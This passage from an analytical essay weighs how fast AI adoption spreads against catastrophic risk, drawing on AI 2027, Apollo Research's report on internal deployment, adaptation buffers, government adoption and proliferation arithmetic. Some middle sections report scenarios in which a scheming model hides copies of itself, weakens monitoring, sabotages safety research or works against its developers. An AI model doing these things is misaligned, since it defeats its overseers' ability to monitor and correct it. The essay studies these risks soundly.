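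The study measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and software may be unlike other fields. The bottleneck is also not fixed. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for all the tools together, and future systems may need less review. For a risk assessment, the most important gap is that the data largely omit software that organizations build for internal use. Demirer and colleagues show that organizations slow AI down when work has to pass through them, but the most worrying uses may bypass them. A gang that wants to break into a hospital's network doesn't have to publish its tool in an app store or wait for a maintainer to approve the code.

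### Careful users and reckless ones

Critics object that safety rules slow down only those who follow them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative ones. While hospitals were discussing sepsis tools, doctors started using ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding they should.

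*AI as Normal Technology* partly answers this by arguing that wide use can be shallow. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan also still makes the decision. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of influence. A government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session, and the group suspects that American officials did so in 2025, though the government denies it.

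Both sides have a point, but about different risks. The harm from careless medical advice adds up over many patients, so light use and cautious hospitals limit the total. An engineered epidemic could start with one reckless group, and caution elsewhere would not slow that group down. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop it with later defences, such as the screening of orders, so the outcome depends on whether those defences exist in time.

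### Fast adopters in a slow average

AI can spread slowly through society as a whole but very quickly through a small part of it. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and describes a 50-year diffusion process. Lambert also thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work.

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies matter most because they face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own models. If their use of these models is enough to produce vastly more capable systems, evidence about adoption by hospitals and law firms has little bearing on the danger.

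Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a laboratory can't learn everything by itself, because new knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires trials on real people, and societies won't let developers scale up such trials at will. The AI Futures Project answers that this limit depends on how much a system learns from each piece of experience. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. The criticism of the self-driving example is fair, though better learning wouldn't make a five-year drug trial finish sooner.

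Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, goes further and questions whether a system needs outside experience at all. The interview *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (Patel, 2026) reports his argument that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This casts doubt on the premise that harm begins with deployment. But a company that uses a model for its own research has arguably deployed it already. If internal deployment counts, the premise may well be true, but there is little reason to expect deployment to be slow.

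### A technology that helps to improve itself

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson finds that the "normal" view fits much of the economic evidence but doubts that history is a guide to the rest. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says he now believes that AI research will become fully automated. According to Thompson, Clark sees a 60 percent chance that AI will reach the threshold for recursive self-improvement by 2028.

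Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection in their original essay. AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expected automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. More research also might not bring proportionately more progress. In crowded fields, it is harder for new ideas to displace established ones, and AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades. The AI Futures Project agrees that a discontinuity isn't necessary. Its own forecasts contain none, because progress can be continuous and still extremely fast. So an exception for "discontinuities" may not cover the case that worries the critics.

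*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis from August 2026, partly supports both sides. It finds that runaway growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the generation time, the time AI takes to complete one round of improving its successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. But the paper also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

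To illustrate the difference, suppose that each generation doubles capability and the first takes six months. If every generation takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. They add up to 12 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. If the nth generation takes 6/n months instead, the times are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, and their sum has no limit. Capability then never becomes infinite, but it doubles three times in the first year and 27 times in the second. An institution that kept pace through the first year could be far behind by the end of the second.

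The weight this exception deserves depends on how likely such growth is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a conversation in which participants estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Even Erdil's figure is high for an exception to an argument about safety, particularly when the exception could apply within little more than two years.

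## The view that AI companies' own use is what counts

If AI starts to improve itself, heavy use by the company that develops it might alone be enough for a catastrophe or a decisive lead over all rivals and governments. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in such a world that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI".

In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#253*), Kokotajlo ranks five problems that would come with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo worries least about misuse by weak actors, except for biological weapons, and much more about concentration of power, because one to three companies could end up choosing AI's values in secret.

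### One company in *AI 2027*

The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on models that can speed up AI research, and the scenario tracks the speedup with a multiplier. At 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

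| Date in the scenario | Best internal model | Multiplier | Best OpenBrain model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-0, then Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only after competitors have caught up with its previous public model. It keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but also to focus on its own research. The public gets nothing better until July 2027, when rivals are catching up again and OpenBrain sells a weaker, cheaper version of Agent-3.

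Each model helps make the next. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 work on better training methods, and these lead to Agent-3, which can do all the company's coding. OpenBrain then has Agent-3 build practice tasks for the skills it still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running. This work produces Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

The story allows for bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but this only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress because experiments still need computing power. Algorithms also account for only about half of normal progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which grows no faster than before. If AI makes algorithmic progress 10 times as fast, overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

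Very little of this depends on adoption elsewhere. The Pentagon wants OpenBrain's models, but its procurement rules slow their integration. Britain's AI testing institute doesn't see the internal models because its agreement with the company covers only external releases. Wide adoption is a result of the takeoff. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors.

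### From automated research to lost control

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue for the same view in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. They expect companies to keep their best systems internal for longer, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable labour and because selling a model also lets competitors use it. There was already some precedent, since OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

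Their route to a loss of control goes roughly like this:

1. A company puts a new model to work on its own research, possibly with weaker safeguards than a public model would have, since there are no customers to protect or impress.
2. To be useful, the model needs computing power, access to the company's code and permission to change the software that will train its successor.
3. The work outgrows what the staff can check, and a better model replaces the current one before they have finished testing it.
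4. One of the models is "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It hides copies of itself, weakens the monitoring or sabotages safety research.
5. When people notice, the model and its successors have so much access that nobody can take it back.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Stix and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which existing models schemed incompetently. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not that a model would keep it up successfully for months inside a real company.

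Their other scenario could happen even if the AI is perfectly obedient. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the newest system and gradually start using it for their own ends, such as political persuasion or cyber operations. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or expose the plot, and AI systems could replace most of them. Outsiders might see no warning signs, because progress from better software doesn't require conspicuous new data centres.

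To show how fast such progress could be, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and that AI raises this factor to nine. Efficiency would then triple every six months instead of every year. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a multiplier of 2 as *AI 2027* uses the term. With a multiplier of 3, efficiency would triple every four months and grow by a factor of 27 in a year. Neither multiplier would amount to an explosion unless it kept rising.

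Whether it would keep rising is uncertain. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation from acceleration. They consider a company's research mostly automated when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Acceleration becomes dangerous if agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with limited computing power and help from only a few people. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to such rapid progress speculative and say it may never happen. Sabotage by AI agents, however, becomes possible as soon as research is mostly automated, while a decisive lead that nobody outside the company notices probably requires acceleration too.

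### How the forecasts have changed

The dates in *AI 2027* slipped but have begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows Kokotajlo's median moving from 2028 at publication to December 2030 in January 2026. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's main milestone therefore measures adoption by a single company.

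In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They now base their forecast of the automated coder mainly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the milestone in the spring of 2028.

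The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which cuts the wait to 13 months. A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, which makes the wait almost four years, although METR thought its figures were biased downwards.

The update also accounts for the time a company needs to retrain a model before it benefits from a new algorithm. The group's forecasting model had ignored this time, which made its predicted takeoff too fast. The forecasting model still leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which would speed takeoff up. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland gives a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten. In the scenario, it takes only nine months. If the process took ten years,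 other organizations would have time to adopt powerful AI, and one company's use would matter less.

So far the scenario has predicted coding progress better than the world's reaction. The update describes the scenario's early-2026 section on coding automation as very accurate, while the largest error is about public attention to AI, which has not risen in the survey the group chose. China also hasn't merged its AI projects, though it does in the scenario. This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI companies move first and everyone else reacts late. But the speed-up of research is further behind schedule than most other measures, partly because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of the speed-up in 2025.

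### What national adoption figures would miss

If this view is right, national adoption rates are poor predictors of danger. In the scenario's June 2027, the share of American businesses using Agent-1 or something like it could be 20 percent or 80 percent without affecting Agent-3's work at OpenBrain. A country where nearly every firm uses AI but that has no frontier developer would be a less likely origin of this kind of catastrophe than a country with few users and one frontier developer.

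Delays in release would also matter more. If progress were five times as fast as usual, a company that held a model back for three months would keep the public about fifteen months behind, measured at the old pace. Because three months of testing might look like ordinary caution, the length of the delay would be less informative than the uplift from AI inside the company, the share of its computing power that goes to internal research, the gap between its best internal and public models, and the number of people who can use the internal ones.

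National adoption figures would still be evidence about the company's funding, which it needs before any takeoff. In the scenario's 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing, so it depends on customers and investors, as well as on the firms that supply its chips and electricity. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes one in which businesses take years to integrate AI, returns disappoint, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. Slow adoption would then prevent the takeoff from starting. This is plausible, but it hasn't happened so far. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters expect it to keep growing at least fivefold a year. Revenue from a few industries that adopt AI quickly may be enough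 to pay for the research.

### Getting a lead out of the data centre

A company with superintelligence in its data centre doesn't yet control any factories, armies or courts. This is an example of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, and *AI 2027* has to show how its AI gets from one to the other.

Factories are the slowest part. AXRP's interview with Lifland explains that, in the ending where the race continues, AI systems first direct human workers. Robots then build factories that make more robots, in special zones where the American and Chinese governments let the automated economy operate freely. This takes about two years and relies on a lot of cooperation from outsiders. Lifland says that robot doubling times are hard to predict and that the team didn't think much about the exact timing. Sceptics can fairly reply that permits, supply chains and construction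 could make this take many years instead of two. Proponents answer that people have already lost control by the end of 2027, before the robots matter, so slower factories would only delay the outcome.

That answer relies on persuasion of a fairly mundane kind. The AI in the story is an excellent adviser and lobbyist, and OpenBrain's managers let it make their strategic decisions because its decisions are better than theirs. Lifland expects the government to adopt the AI later than the company does, but thinks senior officials will feel pressure to use it when they see how much more productive its users are. The story therefore depends on adoption outside the company, but only by a small number of powerful people.

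Those people could also refuse. In the scenario, a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers, Congress issues subpoenas, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it. Institutions that have hardly adopted AI therefore come within two votes of interrupting the process, and in the alternative ending they do interrupt it. Institutions are also central to Lifland's explanation of why the AI doesn't simply escape. If it escaped, it would have few chips and might get caught, but by staying it can gain influence over the company and then the government.

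Cyber capability is the proponents' best answer, because an attack doesn't require the victim to adopt anything. *AI 2027* describes Agent-2 as only slightly worse than the best human hackers, with thousands of copies able to search for weaknesses at once. Even in the story, though, American cyberattacks on China's leading AI project do little serious damage, because the Chinese have cut its main site off from outside networks. China does steal Agent-2, in an operation whose active part takes under two hours. But OpenBrain keeps much of its lead, and six months later China's researchers are still progressing at only half its pace, mainly because they have less computing power.

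The assumption that one company is clearly ahead has held up less well. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, because the early leader's advantage came mostly from a head start in computing power and others have caught up. Several companies at a similar level could check one another and use their AI systems to watch for rogue AIs. Lifland thinks one company could still pull ahead if the government favours a single supplier, or if the company with the best AI buys chips from its rivals because it can get more out of each one.

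A close race makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it doesn't make a loss of control less likely. Each competitor would have less time for safety work, and the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of competitors, as it does with groups of attackers.

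## The view that the danger lies in defenders and governments falling behind

On this view, risk depends on how quickly those who create a danger adopt AI compared with those who have to absorb it. A company that races ahead is more dangerous when nobody else can check its work or withstand its mistakes, and a gang with a new hacking tool is more dangerous when its targets can't defend against it. A hospital that takes two years to adopt AI is in little trouble if extortion gangs take three, but in serious trouble if they take two months. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring, is therefore itself a threat when the slow adopters are the defenders.

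### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how societies can absorb the dangers of AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, and compare it to adjusting to the warming that happens despite emissions cuts. They think restrictions on models will work less well over time, because training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper and governments can't supervise ever smaller developers.

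Bernardi and colleagues trace a capability through development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation covers the last three stages. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient) to try to steal an arms manufacturer's designs. The company can *avoid* some attempts by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can *defend* itself by training staff to spot the emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. It can prepare a *remedy* by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the thief is selling.

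In simplified form, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. With 20 attempts a year, a 10 percent chance of success and $5 million of damage from each success, the expected annual loss is $10 million. Three measures that each halve one factor would together cut it to $1.25 million, even though none of them is especially effective alone. This reduction is less reassuring for an engineered epidemic, because even half the damage from one success would be a catastrophe.

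Somebody also has to notice the threat, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They point out that countries took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested".

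### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to adapt after people know what a new capability will let bad actors do, but before those actors can get hold of it.

The buffer exists because training the best model costs more every year, while reproducing any given level of performance costs less. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Toner concludes that permanent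 restrictions would be ineffective and oppressive.

Short delays lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting lengthens it by starting it earlier. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as sketches.

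As in the patching example, whether a buffer is long enough depends on when the defender finishes preparing. A hospital that starts two months late and needs six months to prepare will finish after eight months, so it is safe with a ten-month buffer but exposed for four months with a four-month buffer.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it did about as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3, in October 2026.

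These figures are rough. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on public ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they can see. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders. And defenders have less time than the lag suggests if attackers gain access to a closed model. Just Security reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that at least one unauthorized group got in through a vendor.

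A buffer also doesn't help a defender who can't act on what the new models find. A review by Aspen Digital concludes that Mythos and similar models have greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an observation that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

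Biological defences take longer to prepare than software defences. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the companies that control important software. Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for detecting outbreaks take much longer, so a government that waits for a dangerous biological model to appear will probably start too late. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer before models that help novices make known pathogens become widely available had already begun.

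Toner acknowledges that the idea has limits. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking. Toner also doesn't expect an adaptation strategy to work as well against AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. If the danger comes from a company's internal model, as Stix and colleagues fear, there may be no buffer, since the harm could occur before the capability spreads.

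### Vaintrob's case for earlier adoption by government

Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025, gives three reasons why the US federal government, and especially its civilian agencies, should adopt AI sooner.

One is the capacity to respond. AI could help officials test new models quickly, check compliance with export controls and look for weaknesses in public infrastructure. If officials lack such help, companies might take increasingly consequential actions that regulators don't understand. Vaintrob sees a precedent in the 2008 financial crisis, when monitoring hadn't kept up with the growing complexity of finance. The work of adopting AI has to start early because it is tedious. Even a simple-sounding tool, such as one that helps staff find their way around an agency's main portal, could take years, because somebody would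 first have to map and describe every database behind the portal.

Vaintrob also worries that democratic institutions will lose relevance. Companies that use AI well may gain money and lobbying power, and those that supply AI to the government may escape oversight more easily. Power could also shift within the government. An agency that adopted AI early might gradually take over other agencies' work because it could handle more, without anyone plotting to seize control.

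The remaining reason to adopt AI early is to avoid a rushed rollout. An agency that keeps putting AI off may be forced to adopt it after an embarrassing hack or a terrorist attack, with little time for testing. By then there may be fewer suppliers to bargain with, and the models will be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly.

The government's reaction to Mythos gives this account some support. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release in June 2026, banned access to Mythos worldwide less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. They argue that when civilian agencies lack expertise, officials can only crack down or accept whatever happens, and the security agencies tend to take over. But this restriction was rushed, and the government lacked technical staff and established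 tests. Vaintrob recommends both, but an agency could have them while using little AI in its daily work, and giving everyone a chatbot would not by itself provide either.

The gap between government and industry could well grow. Scarce talent, slow procurement, old computer systems and legal requirements won't disappear by themselves, and officials gain little from trying something new that might fail. AI companies use the best models first, and their profits and experience make the next round of adoption easier. Even if the government's lag stays the same length, it falls further behind when progress accelerates. Vaintrob acknowledges that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled, if adoption became a top national priority, or if the government took more direct control of AI development.

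Vaintrob doesn't recommend speed at any price, and lists several dangers of hasty adoption:

- People who control a government's AI systems could secretly steer them, lock in their behaviour or use them to reach sensitive data.
- Reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of the companies that make it.
- Agencies could deploy unreliable systems where failure is catastrophic, such as military systems that escalate a conflict.
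- Other countries could see American adoption as a threat and automate recklessly in response, and the extra demand could speed up the development of dangerous models.

Vaintrob favours measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and organising government data. Safeguards should be light enough to survive a crisis, because overstretched agencies will drop burdensome ones. Vaintrob also suggests preparing outside auditors and standby teams of experts in case the government stays behind. One reader objected that any tool prepared outside government would still need approval, procurement and staff training during a crisis. This is a serious problem for software, but less so for teams that have already been vetted.

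### Objections to faster government adoption

In an online discussion of the essay, another reader went further and argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it. The reader suggested that a government that relied on Microsoft Office would find it hard to ban, even if it turned out to be dangerous. Vaintrob agreed that this is a worry but thought that a government without AI would regulate badly or leave the job to companies. Vaintrob also thought that vendor influence would be worse if the government had no expertise of its own or only one supplier.

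A dispute in 2026 tested the US government's dependence on an AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", while the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the defense secretary allowed six months to move the services to another provider. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in August that the government could choose its vendor but that the broader measures were "illegal and baseless". In September,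 a Pentagon official said the designation still stood.

So using a company's AI didn't stop the government from attacking the company. This is only partly reassuring, because the government was fighting for fewer limits on its own use of AI, while the critic was concerned about limits that protect the public. Six months is also a long time to spend changing suppliers when the adaptation buffer may be no longer than that.

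The dispute bears on another objection, that governments often act against their people's interests, so making them more capable isn't purely good. Here the supplier set the limits on surveillance, and a government with its own frontier model would not have faced them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a deeper reason for concern. States have been responsive to citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who could replace officials with AI would need less cooperation.

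Vaintrob shares some of this worry but thinks a government too weak to govern AI would be worse. The reply refers to the "narrow corridor", Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that a country does well when state and society grow strong together. As *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the framework in their book, Britain stayed in the corridor, China left it for state dominance after 1949, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has had a persistently weak state. The idea only partly supports Vaintrob, because faster government adoption of AI could push a country out of the corridor if presidents and police forces adopt it while legislators, courts and journalists don't.

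Critics also feared that government contracts would fund a faster race to build powerful AI. Vaintrob answered that private customers and investors matter far more. That is convincing about revenue, but it doesn't address another danger Vaintrob lists, that other countries will feel threatened. The essay advises against treating AI as mainly a military technology, but that impression is hard to avoid while the Pentagon accounts for most federal AI contracts.

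The objection that most limits the argument is that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the ability. One critic thought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was competently written. Vaintrob replied that a government needs both will and ability. To enforce safety testing, for example, an agency needs a law that requires the tests and a way to tell whether companies have run them. Faster adoption therefore helps most where a government already has a duty but can't carry it out.

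### When faster adoption adds new points of failure

When hospitals or agencies adopt the same AI, they can replace many small weaknesses with one that they all share. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, so ten breaches are expected. Then they all install the same AI security agent. It cuts each hospital's chance to 4 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that someone compromises the agent and gets into every hospital. The expected number of breaches falls to about six (0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 100), but the chance of a breach at all 100 hospitals at once rises from practically zero to 2 percent.

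The hospitals are right to install the agent as a defence against ordinary extortion, where the total harm is the sum of the harm to each hospital, but doing so may have made the country more vulnerable to an attack meant to paralyse it. Dividing the hospitals equally among four independent suppliers would leave the expected number of breaches unchanged and make a simultaneous failure of all 100 extremely unlikely. However, failures affecting 25 hospitals would become more common, with a chance of almost 8 percent a year that at least one supplier is compromised. Real suppliers may also build on the same underlying model, which would make them less independent than they appear.

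The agent's permissions matter as much as its maker. An agent that reads network logs and drafts fixes for staff to approve can do limited damage if it fails. One that can change the network by itself gives an intruder another way in, and one that runs essential services can stop them. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and keeping qualified people who can take over, but both reduce the savings that make automation attractive.

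Some laggards can prepare without adopting AI. Backup power for hospitals, a remedy Bernardi and colleagues suggest, works whether or not an attacker used AI, and so does a stockpile of masks. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) treats resilience as always specific to a particular threat. By that standard, a clinic with paper copies of its patient records and no AI may be better prepared for extortion than one that has bought an AI system and connected it to all its other systems.

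## The view that wide adoption is itself the danger

Toner and Vaintrob want defenders and governments to catch up in adopting AI. Other writers worry that wide adoption is itself dangerous, for two unrelated reasons. The first is proliferation, since the more people have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will cause mass harm. The second is disempowerment, which requires no misuse. As AI takes over more work, companies and governments may stop needing people and then stop serving them.

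### One user in a million

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In any large population, a few people would set one off out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and together they would destroy many cities. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it "the apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred, so the danger depends on how many of them have the means.

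The same reasoning applies to an AI model that could help someone cause mass harm. If N people have access and a share p of them would use it that way, the expected number of attackers is Np, and the chance of at least one follows from the earlier formula for independent groups of attackers. With p at one in a million:

| People with access | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
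| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% |

On these figures, uneven access protects everyone, including those who don't have it. But the calculation makes strong assumptions about intent, skill and safeguards.

This view assumes that users are a random sample of humanity and decide independently. A vetted group of 10,000 should contain fewer attackers than a random group of the same size, unless attackers try especially hard to get in.

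It also assumes that everyone who wants to cause harm has the skill to do it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker as separate factors. Some experts consulted for it said the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sorts attackers into five tiers, from numerous unskilled ones to state-level operators, and adjusts the expected harm for how a developer releases the model. Wide access probably adds attackers mainly in the lower tiers, since states already have skilled hackers.

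Finally, the table assumes that safeguards stop no one. Suppose instead that one attacker in a hundred has the necessary skill and safeguards stop nine in ten of those. With 100 million users, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 100 to 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10 percent. If the developer publishes the model's weights and attackers remove the safeguards, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance to 63 percent. With 10,000 users and working safeguards, the chance is one in 100,000. These inputs are invented, but the expected number of attacks stays proportional to the number of users as long as new users resemble the old ones.

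A modest restriction may achieve little, however. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a new technology would take one attacker or thousands. If the residual is one person in a million, it contains 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Halving it helps only if devastation requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, and the chance of this is about 8 percent if each order of magnitude is equally likely. Halving the number of people with access would have the same effect, so access has to be very uneven to offer much protection.

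Limiting access to a few actors protects only against harms that few actors have a motive to cause. Bostrom notes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million would do it, but would be if fear of a rival gave ordinary leaders a reason to strike. Similarly, keeping a model inside three companies does little good if competition pushes all three to take the same risk.

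### Which capabilities to restrict

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn the concern about proliferation into a policy. They would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They would therefore restrict AI that helps with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. As an example of a group that such AI could empower, they cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, despite limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

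They propose tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model weights from terrorists and rogue employees, and verifying customers' identities. The model could then help a verified virologist with requests it would refuse from a new anonymous account. They also think that publishing a model capable of helping to build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. Publication would make the model available to everyone, whereas theft by a government would add one powerful user that can usually be deterred.

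Hendrycks and colleagues want armies and economies to use AI, and they expect successful adoption to help determine a country's strength. Their argument about proliferation supports uneven access only to particular capabilities. Nearly every office and hospital could use AI heavily while only a few thousand people had access to its most dangerous biological capabilities. The argument is therefore no reason for a hospital to delay using AI to defend its network.

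### Why restrictions only buy time

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation isn't permanent. An earlier economic model explains why. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing power for training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

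Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this progress, an idea they adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect makes a given capability affordable to more people, and the performance effect lets a given budget buy a better model. In an invented example, training costs fall tenfold a year, and a dangerous capability initially costs $1 billion. A large company spends $1 billion on training, a smaller firm $10 million and a group of hobbyists $10,000.

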